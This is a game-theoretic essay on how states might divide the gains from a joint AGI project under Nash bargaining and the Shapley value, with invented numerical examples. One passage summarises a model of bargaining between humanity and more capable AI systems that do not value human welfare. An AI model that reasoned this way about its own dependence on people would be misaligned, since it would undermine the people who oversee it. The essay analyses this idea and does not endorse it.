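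This result depends on each side ignoring threats that the other would not carry out. Leader may call its offer final, but Rival can treat that as a bluff if Leader would do better to keep talking after a refusal.

In another version of the model, the parties don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small risk that the talks will collapse for good. Osborne (2018) shows in the lecture slides *ECO2030* that as this risk becomes small, each party gets what it would have after a collapse plus half of what remains. This is the Nash share, and the model reaches it without assuming that the parties care about fairness.

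In Rubinstein's model, the surplus can also be divided unequally, because a more patient party gets more. When offers follow each other quickly, the division depends on the rate at which each party discounts future gains. If Leader's discount rate is 5% a year and Rival's is 10%, Leader gets two-thirds of the surplus. In the two-state deal, it would have 43.3 instead of 40.

The formula can include such differences as *bargaining weights*, which add up to 1. Each state gets its solo payoff plus its weight times the surplus. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the three-state example, Leader would get 55, Rival 32.5 and Supplier 12.5.

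Deciding what to base the weights on is harder. Yu, van Ierland and colleagues (2017), in *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements*, tried five options in a model of climate treaties among 12 world regions: patience, the size of a region's emission cuts, the cost of those cuts, how little it would suffer from climate change, and GDP. Patience and low vulnerability make it easier for a region to hold out, while the size and cost of its cuts seem more like reasons it deserves a larger share. States negotiating over AGI would probably mix the two kinds of argument, each citing whichever helped it.

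Two methods that both base the weights on patience can give very different results. Yu and colleagues make each region's weight proportional to its discount factor, the present value of a dollar received next year. With discount rates of 2% and 4%, the weights are 50.5% and 49.5%. With the same rates, Rubinstein's model would give the more patient party about two-thirds. Rubinstein's model is better suited to predicting what states would agree to, because it derives the weights from what each party loses by holding out.

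Leader may well be the more patient state. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead may be growing as American companies use AI to speed up model development. If so, delay would hurt the laggard more. But an approaching election or nervous investors could make Leader's government impatient too.

The argument from haggling is much weaker for three states than for two. Osborne notes that if all three must agree, every possible division can be an equilibrium. Suppose the states expect a particular division and one of them asks for more. Another can refuse, expecting that everyone will then agree to give it the whole surplus. This deters the demand, however lopsided the original division is. If each state always makes the same offers and responds in the same way, regardless of what has happened before,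 there is only one equilibrium. The surplus then divides equally as delays shrink, but Osborne doubts that this equilibrium is clearly the right one to select. Leader's figure of 46.7 therefore depends mainly on Nash's axioms.

Nash's and Rubinstein's models also leave out any dealings between the parties apart from the bargain, as *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* points out. But Leader and Rival would compete for customers, engineers and military advantage throughout the talks, and each could reward or punish the other between offers.

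### How far behind are the followers?

Real solo payoffs would depend partly on how far the laggard trails, and estimates of that gap for 2026 vary by a factor of two or three.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about 8 months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own paper put the gap at 3 to 6 months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on a broad index of capabilities by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

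The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide.

The lag also depends on which capability is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months in October. British and American government testers also found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A state that wanted AGI mainly for security would have to treat its program as further behind than its lag on the general index.

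*China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This may be consistent with the other figures, since a few points on a test can take months to gain. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

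These estimates suggest a lag of four to nine months, with the larger figures more relevant to security. But a program's value also depends on how much computing power it has. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A laggard that matched the leader's best model half a year later might still only be able to run far fewer copies of it.

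Converting a lag in months into a solo payoff requires an assumption about how countries would profit from AGI. If each country earned money from AGI in its own market and arriving later only postponed that income, a laggard seven months behind would lose about 3% of the value at a discount rate of 5% a year. If the first state to build AGI could shut everyone else out, the laggard might lose all of the value with the same delay.

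### A race with a shared risk

In a winner-take-all race, a state's solo payoff depends on its chance of winning. Suppose the first state to build AGI gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Racing also carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A joint project is worth 100 and avoids that risk because neither state has to hurry. These numbers are invented too, and the example omits Supplier for simplicity.

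If the odds of winning are 70 to 30 in Leader's favour when there is no catastrophe, Leader's solo payoff is 90% of 70, or 63, and Rival's is 27. The surplus of 10 comes entirely from avoiding the catastrophe, and the Nash shares are 68 and 32. If Leader pulls further ahead and the odds become 95 to 5, the solo payoffs are 85.5 and 4.5, and the shares are 90.5 and 9.5.

In each case, Leader's share is 90% of what the odds alone would give it plus 10% of an even split. The even split counts for more as the shared risk rises, because Leader's lead is worth less when the race is more likely to end badly for everyone. If racing carried a 40% risk of catastrophe, then at odds of 95 to 5 Leader would get 77 and Rival would get 23, even though Rival would have only a 5% chance of winning if the race didn't end in catastrophe.

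The shares stay the same even if a catastrophe is much worse than getting nothing, provided that it is equally bad for both states. If each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, both solo payoffs fall by 10, the surplus rises by 20, and the shares at odds of 70 to 30 are still 68 and 32. If Leader had more to lose than the other state, it would have to accept a smaller share.

A state that is several months behind has better odds of winning when more of the race remains. If AGI were half a year away, a state seven months behind would need a lot of luck to win. If AGI were ten years away, the odds might be nearly even, because a new method or a change in chip supplies could easily reverse a lead of that size. Two governments could therefore agree on the size of the gap but disagree widely about their solo payoffs because they had different forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

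### What risk aversion does to the shares

So far, each state has valued a 63% chance of 100 at 63. A cautious government would accept a guaranteed payoff below 63 to avoid the gamble. In Nash's theory, these attitudes to risk help determine the bargain.

Suppose that a cautious state's utility is the square root of its gains. An even chance of 100 or nothing is then worth the same to it as a certain 25. Maximising the product of the utility gains gives these shares, with Leader's first:

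| | Odds of 70 to 30 | Odds of 95 to 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither state is cautious | 68 / 32 | 90.5 / 9.5 |
| Only Rival is cautious | 79.5 / 20.5 | 94.5 / 5.5 |
| Only Leader is cautious | 55.7 / 44.3 | 84.1 / 15.9 |
| Both are cautious | 68.5 / 31.5 | 89.8 / 10.2 |

If both states are equally cautious, the shares hardly change. If only one is cautious, it accepts a much smaller share in return for certainty. A cautious Leader facing a bold Rival would accept 55.7, less than the 63 it could expect on average from racing. Each government therefore has a reason to seem less worried about the race than it is.

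Leader may have more reason to be cautious, since it has more to lose from an upset. But a government that sees coming second as a threat to its survival may prefer a slim chance of winning to a safe but small share. If Rival's government took that view, Leader would have to offer it more than the share in the table.

### Getting paid during the talks

The calculations have assumed that a state receives its solo payoff while there is no deal, which is not always true. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the right disagreement payoff depends on why the parties want to settle. If they want to settle because they lose by waiting, the disagreement payoff is their income while the talks are stalled. If they fear that an outside event will end the talks, it is what they would have afterwards. What a party could get by choosing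 to leave for good is its *outside option*, which affects the bargain differently.

Suppose Leader's solo payoff is 70, Rival's is 5, and the joint value is 100. If both programs keep running and producing payoffs during the talks, the surplus is 25. Splitting it equally gives Leader 82.5 and Rival 17.5.

Now suppose that neither state receives anything until it leaves the talks. Two equally patient states would normally split the 100 evenly. But Leader can get 70 by leaving, so Rival has to match that outside option. Rival need not offer more, because Leader has no better alternative. Leader therefore gets 70 and Rival gets 30. If Leader's program were worth only 45, its threat to leave would not be credible, and each state would still get 50.

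| Solo payoffs (Leader, Rival) | Shares if the programs pay during talks | Shares if they pay only after a state leaves |
|---|---:|---:|
| 45, 5 | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 |
| 70, 5 | 82.5 / 17.5 | 70 / 30 |
| 70, 25 | 72.5 / 27.5 | 70 / 30 |
| 80, 5 | 87.5 / 12.5 | 80 / 20 |

The third row matters most for a laggard. Raising Rival's solo payoff from 5 to 25 increases its share by 10 if the solo programs produce their payoffs during talks. If they produce them only after someone leaves, Rival's share doesn't change, because 25 is still less than the 30 it was already getting. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) found that actual bargains fitted this prediction well.

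Economists have had a similar argument about wages. Hall and Milgrom argue in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain* (2007) that once a job-seeker and an employer have found each other, neither can credibly threaten to walk away, only to hold out for a better deal. What the job-seeker could get elsewhere then has little effect on the wage, and the costs of delay matter more.

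A state that holds out in AGI talks still has its laboratories, which can go on training models, selling access to them and supplying the armed forces. A job-seeker who holds out in a wage negotiation, by contrast, is not yet earning the wage. Leader can pursue its solo program without leaving the talks, and would finish it if they went on long enough. For a program that keeps running, 82.5 and 17.5 is therefore the better estimate.

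AGI could arrive during the talks and end them, much like the outside event in the breakdown model. Leader's solo payoff therefore affects the shares, even though most of the 70 would arrive only once AGI existed and Leader would get little of it during a few months of stalled talks. Binmore and colleagues' 1989 survey gives a formula that covers both delay and breakdown. Suppose that the states discount the future at 5% a year, earn nothing before the race ends and expect it to last ten years on average. Their disagreement payoffs are then two-thirds of their solo payoffs, and the shares are 71.7 and 28.3. If they expect the race to last only two years, their solo programs count for more and the shares are 79.5 and 20.5.

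If both states paused training while they negotiated, their solo programs would become outside options that neither could use without breaking off the talks. In the example, Leader's share would fall from 82.5 to 70. A laggard would therefore have a reason to demand a pause before talks began, and a front-runner would have a reason to refuse one, even if both thought it would make AGI safer. The states could keep a pause from affecting the shares by agreeing in advance to calculate them as though the programs had kept running.

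With three or more states, one state may also leave the talks while the others still make a deal, so its payoff from leaving may differ from its payoff with no deal. In the climate model, a region that stays out still benefits from the emission cuts of those that sign. Yu and colleagues found larger stable coalitions and deeper cuts when they treated this benefit as each region's outside option than when they ignored it. In the AGI example, Rival might leave while Leader and Supplier continued together. It could end up with less than 20, because it would face a stronger competitor, or with more, if it could copy their models. An agreement that gave Rival its Nash share would hold only if that share was more than Rival could expect from leaving.

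### Every seat gets a part

When the surplus is split equally, each state's share depends on how many states are bargaining. Suppose Supplier broke up into two countries, one that made the chip-making machines and one that made the chips, and neither could produce AGI alone. The project would have the same resources as before, but the surplus of 50 would divide into four parts of 12.5. Leader would fall from 46.7 to 42.5 and Rival from 36.7 to 32.5, while the two new countries would together get 25, up from Supplier's 16.7.

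Giving seats to states that contributed nothing would have a larger effect. If Leader, Rival and Supplier admitted 35 such states, each of the 38 members would get 1.3 from the surplus. The newcomers would receive 46 in total, while Supplier, whose machines raise the project's value from 70 to 100, would get 1.3. Laggards that merged into a single bloc would give up seats, and with them part of the surplus, unless they kept separate bargaining weights.

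The usual defence is that every member has a veto in Nash's model. If the project could not go ahead without a state's signature, that state could hold out for as much as anyone else, even if it had no chips. This is a reasonable prediction for a body that decides by unanimity, but a poor one for a project that the other states could start without the extra members, because they would not invite them.

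Weights could also remove the problem. The two halves of Supplier could split one weight between them, and the 35 newcomers could have a weight of zero. But somebody would have to decide each state's weight. If the states based the weights on what each one added to the project, they would need the kind of estimates that made the Shapley value difficult to apply.

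## When do the two rules agree, and what happens as the leader pulls ahead?

In the running example, the choice of rule hardly matters. The Shapley value gives Leader 48.3, Rival 35.8 and Supplier 15.8, while Nash bargaining gives them 46.7, 36.7 and 16.7. The rules would agree exactly if there were only two states, but with three the difference depends on what each pair could achieve, and it can be much larger than it is here.

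### Two states

Two states can join in only two orders. If Leader comes first, it adds v(Leader), its solo payoff. If it comes second, it adds v(Leader, Rival) − v(Rival). Its Shapley share is the average of the two, which we can rearrange:

[v(Leader) + v(Leader, Rival) − v(Rival)] / 2 = v(Leader) + [v(Leader, Rival) − v(Leader) − v(Rival)] / 2

The bracket on the right is the surplus from the two-state deal, so the Shapley value gives Leader its solo payoff plus half the surplus. This is also Leader's Nash share, and the same holds for Rival. With the original numbers, both rules give Leader 40 and Rival 30.

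The choice of rule would therefore not affect a deal between the United States and China alone. An American negotiator might favour the Shapley value because it rewards contributions, and a Chinese negotiator might favour Nash bargaining because it splits the surplus equally, but they would be asking for the same division. They could still disagree about what each country's own program was worth, which would matter far more.

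The rules agree only if they use the same inputs. For instance, if one side gets a larger bargaining weight under Nash bargaining, the ordinary Shapley value gives a different split. The rules can still agree when delay is costly. *A strategic approach for the discounted Shapley values* (Calvo and Gutiérrez-López, 2014) adapts the Shapley value to talks in which waiting is costly. With two parties, each gets the same fraction of its solo payoff, and they split the remainder equally. The fraction is the yearly risk of breakdown divided by the sum of that risk and the discount rate. In the last section's example of a ten-year race with a 5% discount rate, the fraction is two-thirds, and the shares are 71.7 and 28.3, the same as under Nash bargaining.

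The choice of rule would matter if a third party had to have a share. For example, Taiwan might insist on being a party to the deal, or American AI companies might negotiate separately from their government. If the two governments instead bought what they needed from a supplier at a fixed price, they would subtract that price from the total gains, and the rules would still agree.

### Three states

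With three states, a Shapley share consists of the state's solo payoff, half of each pair surplus it belongs to, and a third of what is left of the full surplus after subtracting all three pair surpluses. A Nash share is the solo payoff plus a third of the full surplus. Subtracting one from the other removes the solo payoff and the full surplus. What remains is half of the state's own two pair surpluses minus a third of all three, or

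Shapley share − Nash share = [w(own first pair) + w(own second pair) − 2 × w(the others' pair)] / 6

In the original example, each pair that includes Leader produces a surplus of 20, and Rival and Supplier together produce 15. Leader therefore gets (20 + 20 − 30) / 6, or about 1.7, more under the Shapley value than under Nash bargaining. For Rival and Supplier, the difference is (20 + 15 − 40) / 6, so each gets about 0.8 less. A state does better under the Shapley value if the pairs it belongs to produce more surplus, on average, than the pair that excludes it.

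The formula does not include the value of the full project. If a breakthrough raised the three-state project's value from 100 to 150 and changed nothing else, every share would rise by 16.7 under both rules, and the differences would stay the same.

The rules agree for all three states only if the three pair surpluses are equal. In Serrano's pure bargaining problem, for example, every pair surplus is zero. The rules would also agree if each pair had a surplus of 15. The shares in the original example are so similar because its pair surpluses of 20, 20 and 15 are close to equal.

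With three states, the Shapley share is also exactly halfway between the Nash share and the share under a third rule, which pays each state what it adds by joining last, then adjusts every payment by the same amount so that the total equals the project's worth. In the original example, the states add 65, 50 and 30 by joining last, which totals 45 more than the project is worth. Taking 15 from each leaves 50, 35 and 15. Averaging these with the Nash shares of 46.7, 36.7 and 16.7 gives the Shapley shares. *Coincidence of and collinearity between game theoretic solutions* (1991) proves a similar result for a class of games with any number of players, in which the Shapley value is a weighted combination of the same two rules.

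Both rules can be seen as extending the equal split between two states. Under Nash bargaining, all three states gain equally compared with having no deal, while under the Shapley value, any two states gain equally from each other's presence. For example, the Shapley value gives Leader 40 in a deal with Rival alone and 48.3 once Supplier joins, a gain of 8.3. Supplier also gains 8.3 from Leader's presence, because it gets 7.5 in a deal with Rival alone and 15.8 once Leader joins. Under Nash bargaining, Leader gains 6.7 from Supplier's presence and Supplier gains 9.2 from Leader's. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López prove that the Shapley value is the only rule that makes these gains equal for every pair and divides the full value.

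### What a state has left after refusing

The formula gives the gap between the two rules but doesn't explain how talks might lead to either one. *Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) describes a single bargaining procedure that can lead to either. In each round, a randomly chosen state among those still in the talks proposes a division, which takes effect only if all the others accept it. If any state refuses, either the same states go to another round, or the proposer has to leave with only its solo payoff and the rest bargain among themselves.

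The state that leaves is the proposer, not the one that refused. This gives the proposer a threat, because if it leaves, the others lose whatever it would have added. It can offer each of them exactly what they would expect to get without it, and keep the rest.

Suppose a refusal always removes the proposer. If Leader's proposal fails, Rival and Supplier can still make 35 together. Rival would expect 27.5 of that and Supplier 7.5, so Leader must offer them those amounts and can keep 65. The same reasoning gives the other proposals in the middle column below. The right-hand column assumes that no pair could produce any surplus, so a state that refuses can expect only its solo payoff.

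| Who proposes | Leader / Rival / Supplier, if the others can still make a deal | Leader / Rival / Supplier, if only all three together produce a surplus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leader | 65 / 27.5 / 7.5 | 80 / 20 / 0 |
| Rival | 40 / 50 / 10 | 30 / 70 / 0 |
| Supplier | 40 / 30 / 30 | 30 / 20 / 50 |
| **Average** | **48.3 / 35.8 / 15.8** | **46.7 / 36.7 / 16.7** |

The averages in the middle column are the Shapley shares, and those in the right-hand column are the Nash shares. Both columns use the same procedure and differ only in how much a state could still get after turning down an offer.

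If a refusal usually leads to another round instead of a departure, the averages stay the same but the three proposals move closer together, so no state gains much from the luck of going first. The result assumes that each state judges an offer by its size and by who is still in the talks, and ignores earlier rounds. Without that assumption, other equilibria may exist, as with the three-state talks in the last section. But Serrano notes that with three states, the Shapley result holds without it as long as the chance of another round is at most one half.

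The procedure also works when gains don't divide like money. If the risk of removal is small, it then leads to an extension of the Shapley value by the game theorists Maschler and Owen, which matches Nash's solution in pure bargaining problems. Two states always have a pure bargaining problem, since no smaller group could produce anything extra. So under this extension, the two rules would still agree if the United States and China were trading access to models and promises about security.

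Under Nash bargaining, a refusal ends the whole project. Under the Shapley value, the others can go on without the state that refused, but that alone doesn't strengthen its position. A refusal helps a state only if it can still make a deal with someone else. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López also consider a version in which the state that refused has to leave. This version leads to an equal division, or to the Nash share if that state keeps its solo payoff. The other two can still go on, but a state that refuses will have no partner, so the proposer can offer it just its solo payoff.

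In real talks, a failed proposal could leave out either the state that rejected it or the state that made it. If Leader proposed a treaty and Rival rejected it, Leader might well continue with Supplier and leave Rival out, which would favour Nash shares. But Rival and Supplier might both reject the treaty and start their own project without Leader. If states expect the proposer to be left out in this way, the Shapley value is the better prediction.

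Expelling a state from talks may seem artificial, but Ju and Vidal-Puga, in *Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, reach the same results with a procedure that excludes nobody. The states speak in random order. The first proposes a rule for dividing whatever any group of states might produce. Each later state can join an existing group and accept its rule, or propose a new rule to everyone. Any group that accepts the new rule merges with the proposer. If all the states end up in one group, its rule applies. Otherwise, they may start again, or the talks may end with each group dividing what it can produce by itself. This looks more like diplomacy, in which blocs form and later merge.

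When gains are transferable, the average outcome of this procedure is the Shapley value. In pure bargaining problems, it approaches Nash's solution as the chance of starting again approaches 100%. Both procedures link the Shapley value to deals among some of the members and Nash bargaining to unanimity, so the link doesn't depend on one particular way of negotiating.

### A wider gap

Now suppose Leader has pulled ahead. Its own program is worth 70 instead of 30, Rival's is worth 5, and the full project is still worth 100. These numbers are also invented.

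| States working together | What they could produce | Surplus over their solo payoffs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leader alone | 70 | – |
| Rival alone | 5 | – |
| Supplier alone | 0 | – |
| Leader and Rival | 80 | 5 |
| Leader and Supplier | 90 | 20 |
| Rival and Supplier | 10 | 5 |
| All three | 100 | 25 |

Leader still gains a lot from Supplier's machines, but little from a partner whose models are well behind its own. The shares change as follows:

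| | Nash, narrow gap | Shapley, narrow gap | Nash, wide gap | Shapley, wide gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leader | 46.7 | 48.3 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| Rival | 36.7 | 35.8 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Supplier | 16.7 | 15.8 | 8.3 | 10.8 |

Leader gets most of the gains under either rule. But Rival and Supplier change places. Nash bargaining puts Rival ahead by 5, which is exactly the difference between their solo payoffs, because each gets an equal part of the surplus. The Shapley value puts Supplier ahead by 2.5, because Supplier is the more useful partner for Leader. (Together, Leader and Supplier would get only 86.7 under Nash bargaining, less than the 90 they could make as a pair.)

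To see when the order reverses, we can compare the two followers directly. Both belong to the pair that excludes Leader, so that pair's surplus cancels out. Rival's Shapley share minus Supplier's is

v(Rival) − v(Supplier) + [w(Leader, Rival) − w(Leader, Supplier)] / 2

Supplier gets more than Rival if its pair surplus with Leader exceeds Rival's by more than twice the gap between Supplier's and Rival's solo payoffs. Here the pair surpluses differ by 15 and twice the gap is 10, so Supplier gets more. If the leader needs a partner's inputs enough, that partner can therefore get more than one with an AGI program, even if it has no program itself.

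Supplier's advantage lasts only as long as Leader needs the machines. If Leader learned to make most of them itself, the pair might be worth 75 instead of 90. All three pair surpluses would then be 5, and both rules would give 78.3, 13.3 and 8.3. Supplier's Nash share would be 8.3 in either case, because it depends only on the solo payoffs and the value of the full project. A leader's efforts to replace a supplier would therefore reduce the supplier's share only under the Shapley value, unless they also changed a solo payoff or the value of the full project.

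The outcome of talks may fall between the two rules. Suppose that when a refusal causes a breakdown, there is some chance that the others carry on without the proposer. Otherwise, every state gets its solo payoff. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López analyse a procedure of this kind. With three states, each state's share is its Nash share plus that chance times the difference between its Shapley and Nash shares (Shapley minus Nash). If the chance is one half, the wide-gap shares are 79.6 for Leader, 10.8 for Rival and 9.6 for Supplier. At two-thirds, Rival and Supplier get 10 each. So which follower gets more may depend on how likely the remaining states are to regroup after the talks collapse, which neither follower can observe beforehand.

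### How far apart the rules can get

As the gap widened, the surplus halved from 50 to 25, but the largest difference between the rules rose from 1.7 to 5 because the pair surpluses became less equal. There is a limit to how large this difference can get.

If a group can always produce at least as much together as its parts could separately, no pair's surplus can be negative or exceed the surplus of the full project. A state's Shapley share then exceeds its Nash share by the most when each of its own pairs can produce the whole surplus and the other pair can produce none of it. The difference is two surpluses divided by six, or a third of the surplus. If instead the other pair can produce the whole surplus and the state's own pairs none of it, the state's Shapley share falls short of its Nash share by the same amount. The two rules can therefore differ by at most a third of the surplus for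 any of the three states, which is 16.7 in the narrow-gap example and 8.3 in the wide-gap one.

The examples with a compute threshold reach both limits. When the threshold is 75%, Leader can meet it with either partner, and gets 66.7 under the Shapley value and 33.3 under Nash bargaining. When the threshold is 85%, Leader can meet it only with Rival, and Supplier gets nothing under the Shapley value and 33.3 under Nash bargaining.

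With more members, the rules can differ much more. A state adds no surplus when it joins first, and at most the whole surplus otherwise. Among n members, its Shapley share can therefore include up to (n − 1)/n of the surplus, while its Nash share includes 1/n. The gap can be half the surplus with four members and about 95% with 38, the number of founding members of China's AI organization. It would be that large if one state could produce the whole surplus with any single partner and the others could produce none without it. A member's Shapley share can fall below its Nash share by at most 1/n of the surplus, because it always receives at least its solo payoff.

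Now suppose Leader moves still further ahead, so that its solo payoff rises to 90 and Rival's falls to 2. Leader and Supplier have a pair surplus of 7, and the other two pairs have 1 each. The full project's surplus is only 8. Nash bargaining gives Leader 92.7, Rival 4.7 and Supplier 2.7, while the Shapley value gives them 93.7, 2.7 and 3.7. As Leader's solo payoff approaches 100, the surplus and the differences between the rules approach zero, and Leader gets nearly everything.

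The choice between these rules changes Leader's share by about 1% and Rival's by more than 40%. The followers might therefore fight hard over a choice that Leader barely cares about.

However, a bigger lead reduces the followers' absolute shares only if Leader can now do alone what it used to need them for. Suppose that in the narrow-gap example Leader found a use for AGI worth an extra 100 to every group that included Leader. Leader would get all of the extra 100 under either rule. The full project would now be worth 200, and Rival and Supplier would each get a smaller percentage of it but the same amount as before.

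*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of bargaining between humanity and far more capable AI systems. If the AI places no value on human welfare, a division can leave both sides better off than they would be apart only if the AI still depends enough on what people supply. The AI's capability and bargaining power don't affect this condition. Mohseni assumes that dependence will fall as capability rises, because machines will eventually be able to do all the work humans do. The analogy with states is imperfect, but a front-runner could likewise use its AI to replace a partner's factories or researchers. How quickly it could do so would affect its partners' shares more than the front-runner's lead on a benchmark would.

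### When the leader can win but not safely

Cooperation may provide a benefit that the leader can't get by pulling further ahead. Suppose that Leader is certain to win a race unless a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. If Rival keeps racing, the risk of that catastrophe is 20%. An agreement between Leader and Rival removes the risk, whether or not Supplier joins.

Leader's solo payoff is then 80, and the other two would get nothing alone. Together, Leader and Rival could get 100, Leader and Supplier 80, and Rival and Supplier nothing. The full project is worth 100, so the surplus is 20. Nash bargaining gives Leader 86.7 and each of the others 6.7. The Shapley value gives Leader 90, Rival 10 and Supplier nothing.

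These shares stay the same however far ahead Leader gets, as long as Rival's racing continues to create the risk. That condition might not hold in practice. A government with no chance of winning might give up, and Leader could then get the full 100 without an agreement. A large lead might also let Leader slow down enough to remove most of the danger, even if Rival kept racing. Rival gets its 10 because it is willing and able to make the race dangerous, whether or not it deserves a share for that.

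Whether the two rules agree also depends on which states have to sign. If Supplier could restart the race by selling its machines to another country, the risk might disappear only when all three states agreed. No pair would then produce a surplus, so the Shapley value would also give 86.7, 6.7 and 6.7. Supplier would get a share for staying in the agreement even though it contributed nothing to the AGI.

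### Crossing the threshold alone

The rules never converge in the catastrophe example, but with a known compute threshold they converge all at once, when Leader has enough compute to build AGI alone. If AGI needs 75% of the three states' compute, Nash bargaining gives each state a third whether Leader has 50%, 70% or 74%, because the solo payoffs are all zero.

The Shapley value gives Leader 66.7 and the others 16.7 each. Ju and Vidal-Puga's example has the same pattern, with a total of 6 divided into 4, 1 and 1. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure shows why Leader does not get everything, even though the others can do nothing without it. When Leader proposes, it can keep all 100. When Rival proposes, a refusal would leave Leader and Supplier to split the 100 equally, so Rival has to offer each of them 50. Supplier gets this 50 even though Leader could easily replace it with Rival. Serrano explains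 a similar game the same way, observing that when a weaker player proposes, power shifts from the strongest player to the other weak player.

Once Leader has 75%, it can build AGI alone, and both rules give it everything. Its share jumps from 33.3 to 100 under Nash bargaining and from 66.7 to 100 under the Shapley value, so a leader just below the threshold would gain twice as much by crossing it under Nash bargaining. It would have a strong reason to drag out the talks while it built more data centres, and the other two would have an equally strong reason to sign before it finished.

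Real states would not know exactly where the threshold was, which would make the jump smaller. Suppose that they think 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% are equally likely. Suppose too that whatever compute Leader doesn't have, Rival has two-thirds of it and Supplier one-third. Leader's shares are then:

| Leader's part of the compute | Nash, threshold known to be 75% | Shapley, threshold known to be 75% | Nash, threshold uncertain | Shapley, threshold uncertain |
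|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 70% | 33.3 | 66.7 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 75 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 83.3 | 87.5 |

When the threshold is uncertain, the rules converge gradually. Going from 70% to 80% of the compute raises Leader's Nash share by 16.7, instead of 66.7 with a known threshold, and its Shapley share by 12.5 instead of 33.3. Leader would then gain much less by delaying the talks to add a few more data centres. But if it privately learned that 75% was enough, it would know they were worth far more than the other two states believed.

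## Does the power to do damage earn a share?

In most of the examples so far, a state that turns down a deal carries on with its own program. It could also hurt the other side, such as by sabotaging its project or refusing to sell it chips. Both rules have versions in which this ability earns a state a larger share, even if the state never uses it.

### Choosing what happens if talks fail

In his first paper on bargaining, Nash took the disagreement payoffs (what each party would get without a deal) as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to parties who can influence these payoffs. Each party first commits to a *variable threat*, an action it will take if talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement payoffs, and the parties then split the surplus over those payoffs equally.

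When gains are transferable, the disagreement payoffs affect the split only through the gap between them. Let s be the joint total and d be Leader's disagreement payoff minus Rival's. Leader gets (s + d) / 2 and Rival gets (s − d) / 2. This is a simple form of the result that *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) credits to Shapley. Leader chooses its threat to make d as large as possible, and Rival chooses its own to make d as small as possible.

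Suppose again, with invented numbers, that Leader's solo payoff is 70, Rival's is 5 and the joint total is 100. If neither can hurt the other, d is 65 and the shares are 82.5 and 17.5, the ordinary Nash shares. Now suppose that Rival could reduce Leader's solo payoff by 40, losing 5 itself. Without a deal, Leader would have 30 and Rival would have nothing, so d falls to 30 and the shares become 65 and 35. Rival's share doubles even though Rival adds nothing more to the project.

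A threat is worth half the difference between the damage it would do and what the state making it would lose by carrying it out, which is 17.5 here. If the sabotage hurt Rival as much as Leader, the threat would be worth nothing. Rival would therefore pay up to 17.5 for the means of sabotage, and Leader would pay up to the same amount for a complete defence, though neither expense would improve the AGI.

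A threat need not involve an attack. Rival could threaten to publish its best models for anyone to use, which would reduce what Leader earned by selling access to its own. Rival would lose income too, but less than Leader if it had few customers.

### Threats among many states

In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, the working paper behind the 2021 article, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) extend Nash's idea to any number of players. They treat each possible group as one team and everyone else as another. A group's threat power is the highest value it can guarantee for its total payoff minus the outsiders' total payoff. To find a state's share, they average the threat power of all the groups of each size that include the state, then average those figures over all the sizes.

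John Harsanyi had proposed the same solution in 1963, but his procedure was hard to compute. Kohlberg and Neyman also showed that the solution follows from axioms much like Shapley's, plus the axiom that nobody gets anything if no group has any threat power.

If no state can hurt another, the formula gives the ordinary Shapley value. In the wide-gap example from the last section, suppose instead that Rival can destroy 40 of the value held by any group that includes Leader but not Rival, losing 5 itself. Alone, Leader would have 30 and the other two would have 5, so Leader's threat power is the difference, 25. Its threat power averages 65 with one partner and is 100 with both. Leader's share is the average of 25, 65 and 100, or 63.3, down from 80.8.

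Supplier could threaten Leader too, by saying it will halt the ordinary machine sales that Leader's solo program relies on. Suppose halting them would lower Leader's payoff by 30 and Supplier's by 10.

| | Leader | Rival | Supplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No threats | 80.8 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Rival can sabotage Leader | 63.3 | 25.8 | 10.8 |
| Supplier can halt sales to Leader | 70.8 | 8.3 | 20.8 |
| Both | 53.3 | 25.8 | 20.8 |

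As with two states, each threat moves half the difference between its damage and its cost from Leader to the state that makes it, and does not change the third state's share. A state with no AGI program and nothing to contribute would also get 17.5 if it could do as much damage as Rival at the same cost.

The results are different when one member can block a project that benefits everyone. Suppose each member gets 1 if the project goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't. With only two members, the blocker gets no extra share, because blocking would hurt it as much as its partner. With many members, it gets about a quarter of the total. A group that includes the blocker can either stop the project, which leaves everyone with nothing, or let it proceed, which puts the group ahead of the outsiders only if it contains more than half the members. The group's threat power is therefore zero until it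 includes half the members, then rises steadily to the full total. The blocker's share is the average over all group sizes, which is about a quarter of the total.

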